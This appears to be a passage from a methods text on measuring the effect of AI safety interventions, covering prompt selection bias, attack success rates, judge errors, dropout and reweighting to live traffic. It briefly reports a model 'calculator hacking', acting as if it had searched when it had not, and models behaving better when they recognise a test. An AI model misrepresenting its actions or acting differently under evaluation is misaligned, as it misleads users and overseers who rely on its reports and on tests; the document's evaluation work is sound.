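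Developers do test on prompts like these. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one set of conversations built around cases that OpenAI's existing models handled badly, and another of adversarial prompts generated to defeat past GPT models. The card calls the earlier models' lower scores on the second set "expected". Its figures for earlier models come from their latest versions, which suggests that those models were run again. Even so, a new model that was just as unsafe overall, but failed on different prompts, would also have scored higher than the earlier models.

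In an earlier card, however, OpenAI used an exact McNemar test to compare GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant on challenging prompts from production, and the newer model scored significantly lower in two categories. It scored 0.703 on gore, compared with 0.867 for GPT-5.3 Instant, and 0.806 on sexual content, compared with 0.857. If some of the prompts were included because GPT-5.3 Instant had failed them, the selection favoured GPT-5.5 Instant, which makes its lower scores more convincing.

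### Prompts chosen by a panel of models

A company that wants a hard test set might try candidate prompts on several models and keep those that most of them fail. Public benchmarks use similar rules. BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of programming tasks, keeps tasks that fewer than half of a panel of models solve, and MMLU-Pro excludes questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, works out how such a rule affects the models on the panel.

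Take one member of the panel and imagine giving its seat to an outside model. The change matters only for items on which the other members' votes leave the decision open. With the member on the panel, the benchmark keeps the open items that the member fails and drops those that it solves. Let $H$ be the set of items kept with the member's vote and $H'$ the set kept with the outsider's. Suppose $e$ items are only in $H$, all of which the member failed, and $l$ items are only in $H'$, all of which it solved. If the member's scores on the two sets are $s$ and $s'$, then

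$$s'-s=\frac{e\,s'+l\,(1-s')}{|H|}\ge 0.$$

For example, let $H'$ contain 100 items, of which the member solves 40. If the member's own vote removes five items it solves and adds five it fails, the member solves only 35 of the 100 items in $H$. A member's own vote can never raise its score, whatever the panel, the threshold or the pool of items.

The result holds only if the answers used in the panel's vote are also the answers scored. In the extreme case, the old version is the only panel member. Keeping only the prompts it failed and reusing its answers guarantees it a score of zero.

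Li measured the penalty by drawing random panels of models from published results. On BigCodeBench, the penalty was 4.07 percentage points with eight models on the panel and 0.39 with 96. On MMLU, the older test from which many MMLU-Pro questions come, it was 6.48 points with eight models and 1.03 with 64. These penalties are large enough to reorder models with similar scores.

Scoring models on fresh answers would probably reduce the penalty without removing it. BigCodeBench has two versions of each prompt, a detailed description of the task and a short instruction. When panels of eight models voted using their answers to the detailed prompts, members lost 4.05 points on those answers but only 1.24 on their answers to the short prompts. Most of the penalty therefore came from the particular answers used in the vote, and the rest from weaknesses that a model shows in both formats. The sign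 of the penalty isn't algebraically guaranteed for answers that weren't used in the vote, and Li cautions that the second format is not an independent rerun.

The selection can also affect the scores of models outside the panel. When half of an eight-model panel came from one model family, other models in that family scored 0.66 points lower than they did on prompts chosen by a more mixed panel, relative to similar models from unaffected families. A retrained model is closely related to the original, so leaving it off the panel doesn't rule out this effect.

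A filter based on one model may be a poor guide to how another model will perform. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a filter for legal multiple-choice questions that should be unanswerable from the options alone. The filter ran until Claude Haiku 4.5 got only 20.4% of the remaining items right with the question hidden. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the selection, got 51.5% of the same items right, also with the question hidden.

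The company should worry if the old version was on the panel and the new one wasn't, because the penalty then makes the new version look safer. It can use models unrelated to either version to choose the prompts, and run both versions again. A larger panel gives each member's vote less weight, but in Li's experiments it didn't reduce the part of the penalty that came from related models. Li also recommends that benchmark builders name the panel and state whether any of the scored answers were also used as votes. For selection rules that don't depend on any model's answers, Li gives a break-even threshold, which matters when generalising beyond the kept items.

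### Prompts that respond to the arm

In a live test, the company chooses at most the first prompt. Later prompts depend on the arm, because a warning from the filter can change what the user types next. They are therefore part of the filter's effect and belong to the outcome.

Suppose the company assigns 100 conversations to each arm. In each arm, 20 users have a risky question and 80 have an ordinary one. The filter's warnings annoy 60 of the users with ordinary questions, who leave before the second answer.

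| | Control | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations assigned | 100 | 100 |
| Conversations with a second answer | 100 | 40 |
| Risky conversations among these | 20 | 20 |
| Unsafe second answers | 10 | 6 |
| Unsafe share of second answers | 10% | 15% |
| Unsafe share of conversations assigned | 10% | 6% |

Dividing the number of unsafe second answers by the number of conversations assigned to each arm compares two randomly assigned groups, and shows that unsafe second answers fell with the filter. Dividing by the number of second answers makes the filter seem harmful, because the filter changed which users stayed. The 40 second answers in the filter arm come from a riskier group of users than the 100 in the control arm. The loss of the other 60 users is a drawback of the filter that the company should report as a separate outcome.

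Different numbers of turns or prompts in the two arms are a sign of this problem. Equal numbers don't rule it out, since the filter may have changed what users ask without changing how often they ask. Adjusting for the difficulty of later prompts doesn't solve the problem, because the filter may have affected that difficulty. The company should instead define one result for each randomised unit, such as whether a conversation contained any unsafe answer, and keep every unit in the analysis.

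Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured how much users adapt. They randomly assigned people to one of several image generators and asked them to reproduce a picture in at least ten attempts. People with DALL-E 3 got closer to the picture than people with its predecessor, DALL-E 2. The researchers then replayed the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3, which split the gain in two. Writing $Q(\text{model},\text{prompts})$ for average similarity to the picture,

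$$\begin{aligned}Q(\text{new},\text{new})-Q(\text{old},\text{old})={}&\underbrace{Q(\text{new},\text{old})-Q(\text{old},\text{old})}_{\text{better model}}\\&+\underbrace{Q(\text{new},\text{new})-Q(\text{new},\text{old})}_{\text{adapted prompts}}.\end{aligned}$$

The better model accounted for 51% of the gain and the adapted prompts for 49%. A test on old prompts alone would have missed about half of the users' gain from the upgrade.

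A safety measure's effect on a fixed set of prompts and its effect through changes in what people ask may have opposite signs. For example, a filter might cut the unsafe rate on recorded prompts from 10% to 4%, but the rate in live use might end up at 7% because people reword blocked questions. Both comparisons are valid. The comparison on recorded prompts gives the effect with prompts held fixed, and the one in live use gives the effect of switching the filter on for people who can react to it.

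Replaying recorded conversations allows a fair comparison but doesn't capture how users would adapt over several turns. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues keep the beginning of a real conversation and have a new model write only the next answer, so both versions can start from exactly the same words. They found no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments that simulated more turns. They also estimated the error from forecasting GPT-5.4's behaviour using conversations that users had held with GPT-5.2. If the simulation had been perfect in every other way, the largest error for any type of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

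### When two attack success rates are comparable

Testers who try to get unsafe answers out of a system react to it more deliberately than ordinary users do. They choose each prompt based on the last answer, so two testers working on different arms will soon be using different prompts. The usual summary of their results is an *attack success rate*, the share of harmful goals for which the tester got an unsafe answer.

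In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat each such rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. This probability depends on which goals are in scope, what counts as success, and the test conditions, including how many attempts the tester gets. They require a meaningful comparison to have both *conceptual coherence*, meaning that the two probabilities are worth comparing at all, and *measurement validity*, meaning that the observed rates measure them accurately.

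The number of attempts is a common reason why comparisons fail the first requirement. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

With $p=0.01$ and $K=392$, this is 0.98. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published comparison of two success rates on the same model, 0.89 and 0.31. The first rate came from picking the most promising of 392 responses to each request, and the second from a single response. They liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

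Giving both versions the same number of attempts per prompt makes their failure rates comparable, but that number still affects which version looks safer. Suppose one version has a 2% chance of giving an unsafe answer on each attempt at any prompt, while another always fails on 2% of prompts and never on the rest. After one attempt per prompt, both are expected to have failed on 2% of prompts. After 50 attempts, the first is expected to have failed at least once on about 64% of prompts, and the second still on 2%. Which rate matters depends on whether the company is concerned about a single careless question or a user who keeps trying.

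Before the draw, the company should therefore fix the number of attempts and the time allowed. It can assign testers to arms at random, treating each tester as one unit and everything the tester types as part of the outcome. If testers can stop when they get discouraged, they may stop sooner against the filter, which will then appear to have blocked attacks that nobody tried. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra with attackers who adapt over several turns use a stated number of attempts, and count the model as successful only if it stays safe in all of them.

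Measurement can also go wrong when the goals are the same. Let $\alpha$ be the true share of unsafe answers, $t$ the share of unsafe answers that a judge marks as unsafe, and $f$ the share of safe answers that it wrongly marks as unsafe. The expected observed rate is

$$t\alpha+f(1-\alpha).$$

Suppose two systems both have $\alpha=0.5$, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. If $t=0.76$ and $f=0.16$ for the first system, its observed rate averages 46%. If $t=0.90$ and $f=0.30$ for the second, its observed rate averages 60%. Equal overall accuracy doesn't prevent this gap, because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on the two systems' answers.

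A sign-flip test would still be valid for the hypothesis that two versions have the same response distribution, but a rejection might reflect only a change of style, even if the judge doesn't know which version produced each answer. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system. The company could have experts mark a random sample of answers from each arm, then correct the rates using the errors they find.

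The prompts may also measure harm poorly. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from one published test. They judged that answering only one of them would clearly break OpenAI's policy, that seven were borderline, and that two were harmless. On such prompts, a version that refuses more will look safer without preventing much harm.

### Prompts dropped after the draw

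Analysts often remove cases after an experiment has begun. The company might drop conversations that a monitor flagged, refusals, or answers that its grading software couldn't read. If the intervention affects which cases remain, the arms are no longer comparable.

*How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2021) reviewed 75 experimental studies published in leading political science journals between 2012 and 2014. It found that 35 (46.7%) selected on or adjusted for something the treatment could have affected. The resulting bias can be of any size and in either direction, and a larger sample doesn't reduce it.

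Dropping refusals from the analysis can break the comparison. Suppose each arm gets 80 harmless requests and 20 dangerous ones, and in the control arm the model answers all 20 dangerous ones unsafely. A new system prompt makes the model refuse 50 of the harmless requests, but it still answers the 20 dangerous ones unsafely. The unsafe rate over all prompts is 20% in both arms. If the company drops refusals because it doesn't consider them real answers, the rate in the intervention arm becomes 20 out of 50, or 40%. If the model had instead refused 10 of the dangerous requests and none of the harmless ones, the unsafe rate would have been 10% over all prompts and 11% (10 out of 90) without the refusals.

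It is better to use an outcome that every unit has. Coppock (2018), in *Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments*, gives an example from an experiment in which researchers emailed election officials under Latino or non-Latino white names. Officials replied to 64.8% of the emails with Latino names and 70.5% of the others. Among those who replied, friendliness was 3.5 points lower for Latino names, a difference that could be due to chance. But friendliness is undefined for officials who didn't reply, and those who replied to Latino names may differ from those who replied to the other names. Measuring whether each official sent a friendly reply keeps everyone in the analysis and gives a clear difference of 6.1 points.

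The company can likewise record whether an unsafe answer reached the user, counting a refusal or a blocked answer as safe. It can separately record whether a useful answer reached the user, so that a system prompt that makes the model refuse everything doesn't look perfect.

Failed grading is harder to handle, because the model answered but nobody knows whether the answer was safe. Such failures can be common and far from random. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) studies models that choose among candidate answers to questions about videos. Discarding those without a readable answer marker removed 22% to 63% of responses. The models chose option "A" at very different rates in the discarded and remaining responses, although "A" was correct about equally often in both. Discarding responses therefore hid a preference for "A" that was clear in the full data.

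The best remedy is for reviewers to grade the missing answers by hand, without knowing which arm each answer came from. If that isn't possible, the company can calculate bounds on the filter's effect. Suppose each arm has 100 answers. Reviewers grade 85 in the filter arm and find eight unsafe, and grade 95 in the control arm and find 19 unsafe. If all the ungraded answers were safe in the filter arm and unsafe in the control arm, the filter would lower the unsafe rate by 16 percentage points. If the reverse were true, it would raise the rate by 4 points.

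*Lee bounds* are narrower, but they assume that anyone who would have stayed in the group with more dropout would also have stayed in the group with less. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) uses them for experiments in which people talked to an AI system. In the first experiment, 32 people dropped out of the group whose conversations challenged a conspiracy theory, three dropped out of a group that had unrelated conversations, and nobody dropped out of a group that read a list of information.

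For the filter, the assumption is that any answer reviewers could grade with the filter would also have been gradable without it. The control arm then has about ten extra graded answers, which the company removes. Removing ten unsafe answers leaves nine unsafe out of 85, and removing ten safe ones leaves 19 unsafe out of 85. The filter arm has eight unsafe out of 85, so the effect lies between −12.9 and −1.2 percentage points, before allowing for chance in the draw. This range applies only to prompts whose answers would be gradable both with and without the filter. If the filter makes some answers easier to grade and others harder, the assumption fails.

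Different dropout rates in the two arms are a clear warning, but similar rates are only mildly reassuring, because the arms may still have lost different kinds of unit. Jahani and colleagues removed participants who made fewer than ten attempts, repeated a prompt five or more times in a row, or didn't finish a survey, which reduced their sample from 2,059 to 1,893. If people with the weaker image generator were more likely to give up, those who stayed may have been unusually patient or skilled, and the comparison would understate the benefit of the better generator.

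A randomisation test on the remaining units is still valid for the hypothesis that the filter changes neither the outcomes nor which units remain. Rejecting this hypothesis doesn't show that the filter affects safety, because it may have affected only what the graders could read.

If the company has paired similar users and one of them drops out, removing the other as well doesn't solve the problem in general. *Revisiting the Analysis of Matched-Pair and Stratified Experiments* (2022) shows that, without further assumptions, the resulting estimate need not be an average effect for any group of people. A user who stayed in the filter arm might have dropped out if assigned to the control arm, and the company can't determine this from the partner's behaviour.

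Dropping ungradable answers causes fewer problems in an offline test where both versions answer the same prompts. If the company drops a prompt whenever either answer is ungradable, swapping the labels doesn't change which prompts remain, so the sign-flip test of equal response distributions stays valid. But the estimated effect leaves out every prompt on which the new version gave an ungradable answer.

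## From the tested prompts and sites to those that matter

A company can run a faultless experiment, act on the result and make its service less safe. Suppose it retrains its assistant to resist manipulation, then compares the new version with the old one on 500 adversarial prompts, which testers wrote to trick the assistant, and 500 ordinary ones. It randomly assigns half of each type to each version and keeps every answer. The new version is better at spotting tricks, but its answers are shorter and sometimes leave out a warning that an ordinary patient needs.

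| Prompts | Unsafe, old version | Unsafe, new version | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 40% | 20% | −20 points |
| Ordinary | 1% | 2% | +1 point |
| Half of each, as in the test | 20.5% | 11% | −9.5 points |
| 1% adversarial, as in live traffic | 1.4% | 2.2% | +0.8 points |

The tested-prompt effect is a fall of 9.5 points and the target effect is a rise of 0.8 points. If $a$ is the adversarial share of the prompts, the effect in percentage points is

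$$-20a+1(1-a)=1-21a,$$

which is zero when $a=1/21$, or 4.8%. The new version lowers the unsafe rate only where more than 4.8% of prompts are adversarial.

The company only needs to know whether the adversarial share is above or below 4.8%. If reviewers label a random sample of 2,000 logged prompts and find 20 adversarial ones, the 95% interval for the share runs from about 0.6% to 1.5%, well below 4.8%.

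It does need to decide whether all unsafe answers count equally, because experiments on unsafe rates can't measure how much harm each unsafe answer does. If an unsafe answer to an adversarial prompt does about five times as much harm as one to an ordinary prompt, the two versions do about the same total harm even when only 1% of traffic is adversarial.

### How different the untested prompts would have to be

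The general formula for the target effect, a sum of the effects on each type of prompt weighted by its share of traffic, requires an effect for every type. Often the company has tested only some of them. In the work on benchmark rankings discussed in the previous section, Li splits the target into the part that a benchmark keeps and the part that it leaves out. If a share $W$ of the target prompts is of kinds that the test left out, then

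$$\tau_{\text{target}}=(1-W)\,\tau_{\text{in}}+W\,\tau_{\text{out}}=\tau_{\text{in}}-Wc,\qquad c=\tau_{\text{in}}-\tau_{\text{out}}.$$

The target effect has the opposite sign to the measured one when the effect shrinks or reverses by more than the *break-even threshold*

$$c^*=\frac{|\tau_{\text{in}}|}{W}.$$

If the company had tested only adversarial prompts, it would have measured a fall of 20 points with $W=0.99$, so $c^*$ is 20.2 points. The effects on the two kinds of prompt actually differ by 21 points, which is just enough to reverse the conclusion. A rise of 0.2 points on ordinary prompts, or one more unsafe answer in 500, would have cancelled the benefit. If the test had left out only 20% of traffic, it would have taken a rise of 80 points on the untested prompts to do so.

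The company can calculate the threshold without results on the untested prompts. The threshold is how large the difference would have to be to matter, and the company still has to find out whether the actual difference is that large.

Li also audited ten popular benchmarks to measure how much they leave out. They cover tasks such as recommending products, retrieving documents and predicting missing facts in databases, but none tests safety. Li could compare seven of the ten with the full collections they came from, and found that they left out between 20% and 99.97% of the units. Six of the seven left out more than half. Five of the ten had restrictions that their documentation didn't fully describe.

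Leaving out most of a collection can reverse a comparison, but it doesn't make a reversal likely. WN18RR, one of the ten, tests how well a method predicts missing links between word meanings in WordNet, a database of English. Li recovered the 71,094 of 112,199 meanings that the benchmark leaves out, trained six methods on the larger collection, and compared every pair of methods with and without the missing meanings among the candidate answers. One of the 15 comparisons reversed. On a score from 0 to 1, the method DistMult led the method ConvE by 0.0057 on the benchmark's candidates, and ConvE led by 0.0104 on the full set. The difference between them moved by 0.0253, well above the break-even threshold of 0.0090.

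Even that reversal disappears under another common scoring method, and also when the missing meanings are reweighted to be as well connected in the database as the ones the benchmark kept. Li's intervals also do not adjust for the number of comparisons. Results were similar for selected sets of coding tasks. SWE-bench Lite keeps 300 of 2,294 software repair tasks, and four of 276 pairs of systems had opposite orders on the subset and the full set. Random subsets of the same size reversed between one and nine pairs.

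Results for safety measures are probably more prone to reversal than these rankings. A system that is better at repairing one program tends to be better at repairing others. But a safety measure acts mainly on dangerous prompts, while many of its side effects fall on ordinary ones, so there is less reason to expect the two effects to have the same sign.

### Forecasts from ordinary traffic and from hard prompts

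Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested which of two sources of prompts better predicted whether an unsafe behaviour would become more or less common after the next release. The first source was recent ChatGPT traffic, from which they sampled conversations uniformly and had the new model write the next answer in each. The second was OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models.

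Across nine kinds of disallowed content and three new releases, the rate in live use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of 27 cases.

| Change in the live rate | Cases | Direction right from ordinary traffic | Direction right from hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.5 or more | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

Ordinary traffic was clearly the better guide to large changes, but the count of 12 correct predictions to 7 slightly overstates its lead. Three of the six misses from hard prompts concern extremism, where neither the old nor the new model gave any unsafe answers to those prompts, so they predicted no direction of change. In the other ten cases, ordinary traffic was right nine times and hard prompts seven times. For smaller changes, neither source did much better than chance.

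Before looking at the live results, Williams and colleagues also preregistered tests of their forecasts for GPT-5.4. They scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed counts, and compared the scores with a sign-flip test across categories. The forecasts from ordinary traffic beat those from hard prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). However, the team had corrected errors in its calculations after seeing the outcomes, and cautions against calling this result confirmatory. A second test compared the forecasts from ordinary traffic with a simpler forecast that every rate would stay the same as under the previous model. The forecasts from ordinary traffic did better in 11 of 20 categories but not on average (p = 0.66), largely because many rates had barely changed.

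The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but live use produced 35.2, about 21 times as many. To find the source of such errors, the team reran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release, so that only the test environment differed from live use. Most of the largest errors remained. The choice of conversations alone caused much smaller errors. The team suspects that the software it used to generate answers differed from the live system, and has since changed that software.

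A representative sample of prompts therefore isn't enough if the test lacks the tools, files or system prompt of the live service. It also matters whether the prompts look like real use. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. If the new version behaves better whenever it recognises a test, its advantage on test prompts won't carry over to users who ask the same things.

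The study's users were not randomly assigned to releases, so the live rates may have changed for reasons other than the model. For a typical category, the rate varied more within one release than between neighbouring releases, although updates to the system prompt may explain some of the variation within a release.

Ordinary traffic is also a poor place to look for very rare failures. A disaster that happens once in ten million conversations probably won't appear in a sample of one million. Hard prompts are useful for finding such failures, even though the failure rate on those prompts is a poor estimate of the rate in live use.

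### When tests measure different things

We can't use traffic shares to decide how to combine tests of different kinds of safety. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four benchmarks, directly and inside three *scaffolds*, which are programs that wrap a model and organise its work. One scaffold, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, gives the parts to separate copies of the model and combines their answers. Its effect on the share of safe answers depended heavily on the benchmark.

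| Benchmark | Problem it looks for | Change in safe answers under map-reduce |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Repeating common falsehoods | −19.4 points |
| BBQ | Social bias | −8.3 points |
| Sycophancy | Telling users what they want to hear | +0.2 points |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | Refusing harmless requests | +6.7 points |

Over all four, map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 points. On a mix of only TruthfulQA and the refusal questions, it would look harmful if more than about 26% of the questions came from TruthfulQA, and beneficial if fewer did. The average effect on sycophancy was almost zero, but Claude Opus 4.6 got 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 Maverick got 18.8 points better.

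Some of these changes come from the format of the questions. The map-reduce scaffold usually dropped the multiple-choice options when it passed a question on, and Gringras found that adding or removing a question's options can move a safety score by 5 to 20 points. Because the two formats need different scoring methods, that gap doesn't show that the models behaved less safely.

The models' ranking also depends on the benchmark. Gringras summarised this dependence with a *generalisability coefficient*, the share of the variation in overall scores that reflects stable differences between models rather than the particular benchmarks and scaffolds. The estimate is 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. With only five models in the calculation, a single overall safety score could be nearly worthless or quite dependable. An earlier post by Gringras, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic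 Scaffolding*, put the coefficient at 0.000 and said that rankings "reverse completely" between benchmarks. The revised analysis of October 2026 doesn't support that strong a claim, but the interval is still too wide to justify basing a release decision on a single overall score.

Earlier work questioned the mix of prompts inside a benchmark. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) grouped prompts on which the same models tended to succeed or fail, then used those groups to weight the prompts in several ways. Scores on four general benchmarks shifted by up to 10%, and one model moved five places in a ranking of 14. The weights don't correspond to any real traffic, so the result shows how sensitive a ranking can be to the mix of prompts, but not which ranking is right.

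### Sampling from traffic and reweighting

The most direct remedy is to draw the test prompts at random from the traffic and then assign the intervention at random. The company can oversample rare prompt types if it knows each prompt's chance of selection and corrects for it. If type $d$ makes up a share $q_d$ of the traffic and has an estimated effect $\hat\tau_d$, the corrected estimate is $\sum_d q_d\hat\tau_d$.

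In the opening example, with 250 prompts of each type in each arm, the raw difference is −9.5 points, with a standard error of 2.1 points and a 95% interval from −13.6 to −5.4. Weighting the types by their shares of traffic changes the estimate to +0.8 points, with a standard error of 1.1 and an interval from −1.3 to +2.9. The data are overwhelming evidence of an effect on the half-and-half mix, but even the sign of the effect on live traffic remains uncertain. Almost all the uncertainty in the weighted estimate comes from the 500 ordinary prompts, so adding adversarial prompts would hardly help. The company would need about 3,700 ordinary prompts for the estimate to be two standard errors from zero.

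If the company didn't draw its prompts from traffic, it can still reweight them, but the result then depends on two assumptions, which Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, calls external unconfoundedness and external overlap. For prompts, external unconfoundedness means that within each type, the average effect is the same on tested prompts as on those in live traffic. External overlap means that every type in the traffic could have entered the test. Random assignment doesn't help make either assumption true.

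Incident reports are likely to violate the first. Suppose the company has 100 reported questions about children's doses, and its filter cuts the unsafe rate on them from 40% to 10%. In the logs, 3% of questions about children's doses get an unsafe answer, so the filter can lower that rate by at most 3 percentage points. Weighting by topic would assume a fall of 30 points. The company could treat reported and unreported questions as separate types, but it has tested none of the unreported ones.

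Comparing the control arm's unsafe rate with the rate in live traffic, type by type, can catch errors like this one. But a match wouldn't prove that reweighting works. Allcott points out that agreement on outcomes without the intervention is in theory neither necessary nor sufficient, because it is the effects that have to agree.

Outside researchers usually cannot access a company's logs and may have to use public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a collection of volunteers' conversations with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent OpenAI traffic. The WildChat forecasts were right 64% of the time about which of two models would misbehave more, which is better than chance but a weak basis for deciding whether to release a model.

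### Bounds for prompts that nobody tested

Reweighting can't account for a type of prompt that had no chance of entering the test. Even OpenAI's large sample of traffic left out conversations with file attachments and all business accounts. The company can calculate the best and worst cases for such types.

Suppose 10% of a company's conversations include a file, its test software can't open files, and the filter lowers the unsafe rate by 2 percentage points on the other 90%. The tested conversations contribute −1.8 points to the target effect. The company's estimate of the rest depends on what it assumes about the filter's effect on conversations with files.

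| Assumption about conversations with files | Range for the target effect |
|---|---|
| None | −11.8 to +8.2 points |
| 1% are unsafe without the filter | −1.9 to +8.1 points |
| Also, the filter never makes a safe answer unsafe | −1.9 to −1.8 points |

The company can check the second row's assumption in its logs. The third row's assumption is reasonable for a filter that can only block answers, if a blocked answer counts as safe. It would be wrong for the retrained model in the opening example, which made some safe answers unsafe. All three ranges leave out the ordinary uncertainty in the estimate of −2 points.

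A small extra test can replace the last assumption. By Li's formula, the filter would have to raise the unsafe rate on conversations with files by 18 points to cancel its benefit elsewhere. If the company draws 40 such conversations at random, runs them by hand with the filter and gets no unsafe answers, it can conclude with 95% confidence that their unsafe rate with the filter is below about 7%, and so that the filter hasn't raised it by 18 points.

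### Many prompts from few sources

A large set of prompts may contain only a few independent ones, because several can come from the same template, topic or user. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made by varying the details in templates. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems, changing only how many templates they came from, and recorded how much one model's score varied between draws. The last column shows how often an ordinary 95% interval, which treats the problems as independent, contained the model's score on the whole collection.

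| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 0.99 |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 0.92 |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 0.69 |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 0.51 |

The interval was about 13.5 points wide in every row. Nothing in the usual calculation reveals that the problems came from ten templates.

Survey statisticians describe this loss with the *design effect*. If each source supplies $m$ prompts, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same source, the variance is larger than for independent prompts by a factor of

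$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

Qiu estimated $\rho$ at 0.74 for the templates. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the factor is 7.7, so 100 problems give about as much precision as 13 independent ones. The formula predicts a standard deviation 2.8 times as large as with 100 templates, but the measured ratio was 3.52. The draws of 100 templates included much of the available pool, so they varied less than the formula assumes. Allowing for the size of the pool raised the predicted ratio to 3.49.

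Resampling whole templates, a common correction, raised coverage only to 0.85 with ten templates, because ten are too few to show how templates differ. Estimating $\rho$ beforehand from other questions and widening the ordinary interval accordingly worked better, giving coverage between 0.93 and 0.98 on the concentrated draws.

Sources don't always matter this much. Software tasks from the same code repository were far less alike, with a median $\rho$ of 0.034. Drawing 40 tasks from two repositories instead of the whole collection raised the standard deviation only from 7.1 to 9.0 points. The company can't guess which case it is in, but it may be able to estimate $\rho$ from earlier tests. On the software tasks, results from ten earlier systems predicted the loss for a typical new one to within about 3%, except when all 40 tasks came from a single repository.

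Qiu studied a single model's score. When two versions are compared on the same prompts, the effective number of prompts depends on how strongly the differences between their scores are correlated within a source. If that correlation were 0.3, 40 incident prompts from eight families of five would give about as much information as 18 independent prompts, and 40 from two families of 20 about as much as six. A company that wants to know only about those 40 prompts doesn't need this adjustment.

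### Which average over sites

Sites raise the same problems as prompts, and there are far fewer sites than prompts. The company first has to decide what to average over. Suppose the filter's effects at its three sites are as follows.

| Site | Conversations a month | Effect on unsafe conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 600 | −6 points |
| Bank | 3,000 | −1 point |
| Council | 2,400 | 0 points |

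The fall averages 2.3 points over sites and 1.1 points over conversations. The filter prevents 66 unsafe conversations a month, but multiplying the site average by the 6,000 conversations would give 140.

The average over conversations suits a company that wants to know how much harm the filter prevents in total. If each customer decides separately whether to buy the filter, the average over sites better describes what a typical customer would gain. *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* (2023) distinguishes participant averages from cluster averages in the same way, for trials that assign whole groups. A regression with site terms may estimate yet another average, as an earlier section explained.

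The company must also say whether it means the sites in the study or a larger population of sites. *An Applied Researcher’s Guide to Estimating Effects From Multisite Individually Randomized Trials* (Miratrix, Weiss and Henderson, 2021) combines this choice with the choice of averaging over individuals or over sites, which gives four quantities that can differ.

An average effect may hide large differences between sites. *Estimating treatment-effect heterogeneity across sites, in multi-site randomized experiments* applies its methods to two job counselling programmes in about 200 French employment offices. The programmes raised employment after six months by 2.4 and 1.9 percentage points on average. After subtracting the noise in each office's estimate, the standard deviations of the effects between offices were about 9.2 and 8.5 points. If the effects followed a bell curve, each programme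 would have lowered employment in about 40% of offices.

A customer with a new site cares more about this spread than about the average. Testing at more sites makes the average more precise, but the result at a new site can still be just as far from it.

### Sites that volunteer

Sites usually enter a study because someone there agreed to it, and the reasons for agreeing may be related to how well the intervention works there. The first customers to accept a filter might have the most dangerous traffic, which gives the filter more harm to prevent. Or they might be the most careful customers, whose other precautions already prevent most of the harm.

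Allcott had unusually good data for measuring this kind of selection. Opower, an American company, sends households letters that compare their energy use with their neighbours' and suggest ways to save. By February 2013 it had run 111 randomised trials with 58 electricity suppliers, covering 8.6 million households. Allcott used the first ten trials, with 508,000 households, to predict the average saving in the next 101.

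The first ten trials showed an average saving of about 1.7% of electricity use. Allcott adjusted this figure in two ways for differences between households, such as electric heating, house size and how their usage compared with their neighbours'. Reweighting the households predicted a saving of 1.67% at the later sites, and a linear model predicted 1.92%. The actual average was 1.26%, so the predictions were 0.41 and 0.66 percentage points too high. If the programme covered the whole country, errors of this size would be worth $560 million to $920 million a year in electricity costs.

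Adjusting for household features didn't remove the error, and the linear adjustment made it worse. More of the later households had electric heating, which was associated with larger savings in the early trials, so the model predicted larger savings at the later sites. The model could not account for why some sites had joined early. Suppliers in richer and more environmentalist areas tended to join first, and their customers responded more. Suppliers also started with customers who used a lot of electricity and had more to save. Investor-owned suppliers were slower to join, and their customers saved less.

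All 111 trials were randomised, so the estimates were valid for the sites themselves. Extrapolating from randomised trials elsewhere was still more accurate than using a non-randomised estimate from the site in question, so Allcott did not conclude that researchers should give up randomisation to study more typical sites.

Allcott distinguishes two assumptions behind generalising across sites. Researchers who apply one site's result to another must assume that the effect on similar people is the same at both, which is rarely plausible. Applying the average from many sites to many others requires only the weaker assumption that the differences between sites cancel out. This assumption holds if the sites were chosen at random, but it failed for Opower even with ten sites around the country. Allcott doubts that even all 111 sites would give an unbiased prediction for the nation.

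### Sites as draws from a hypothetical population

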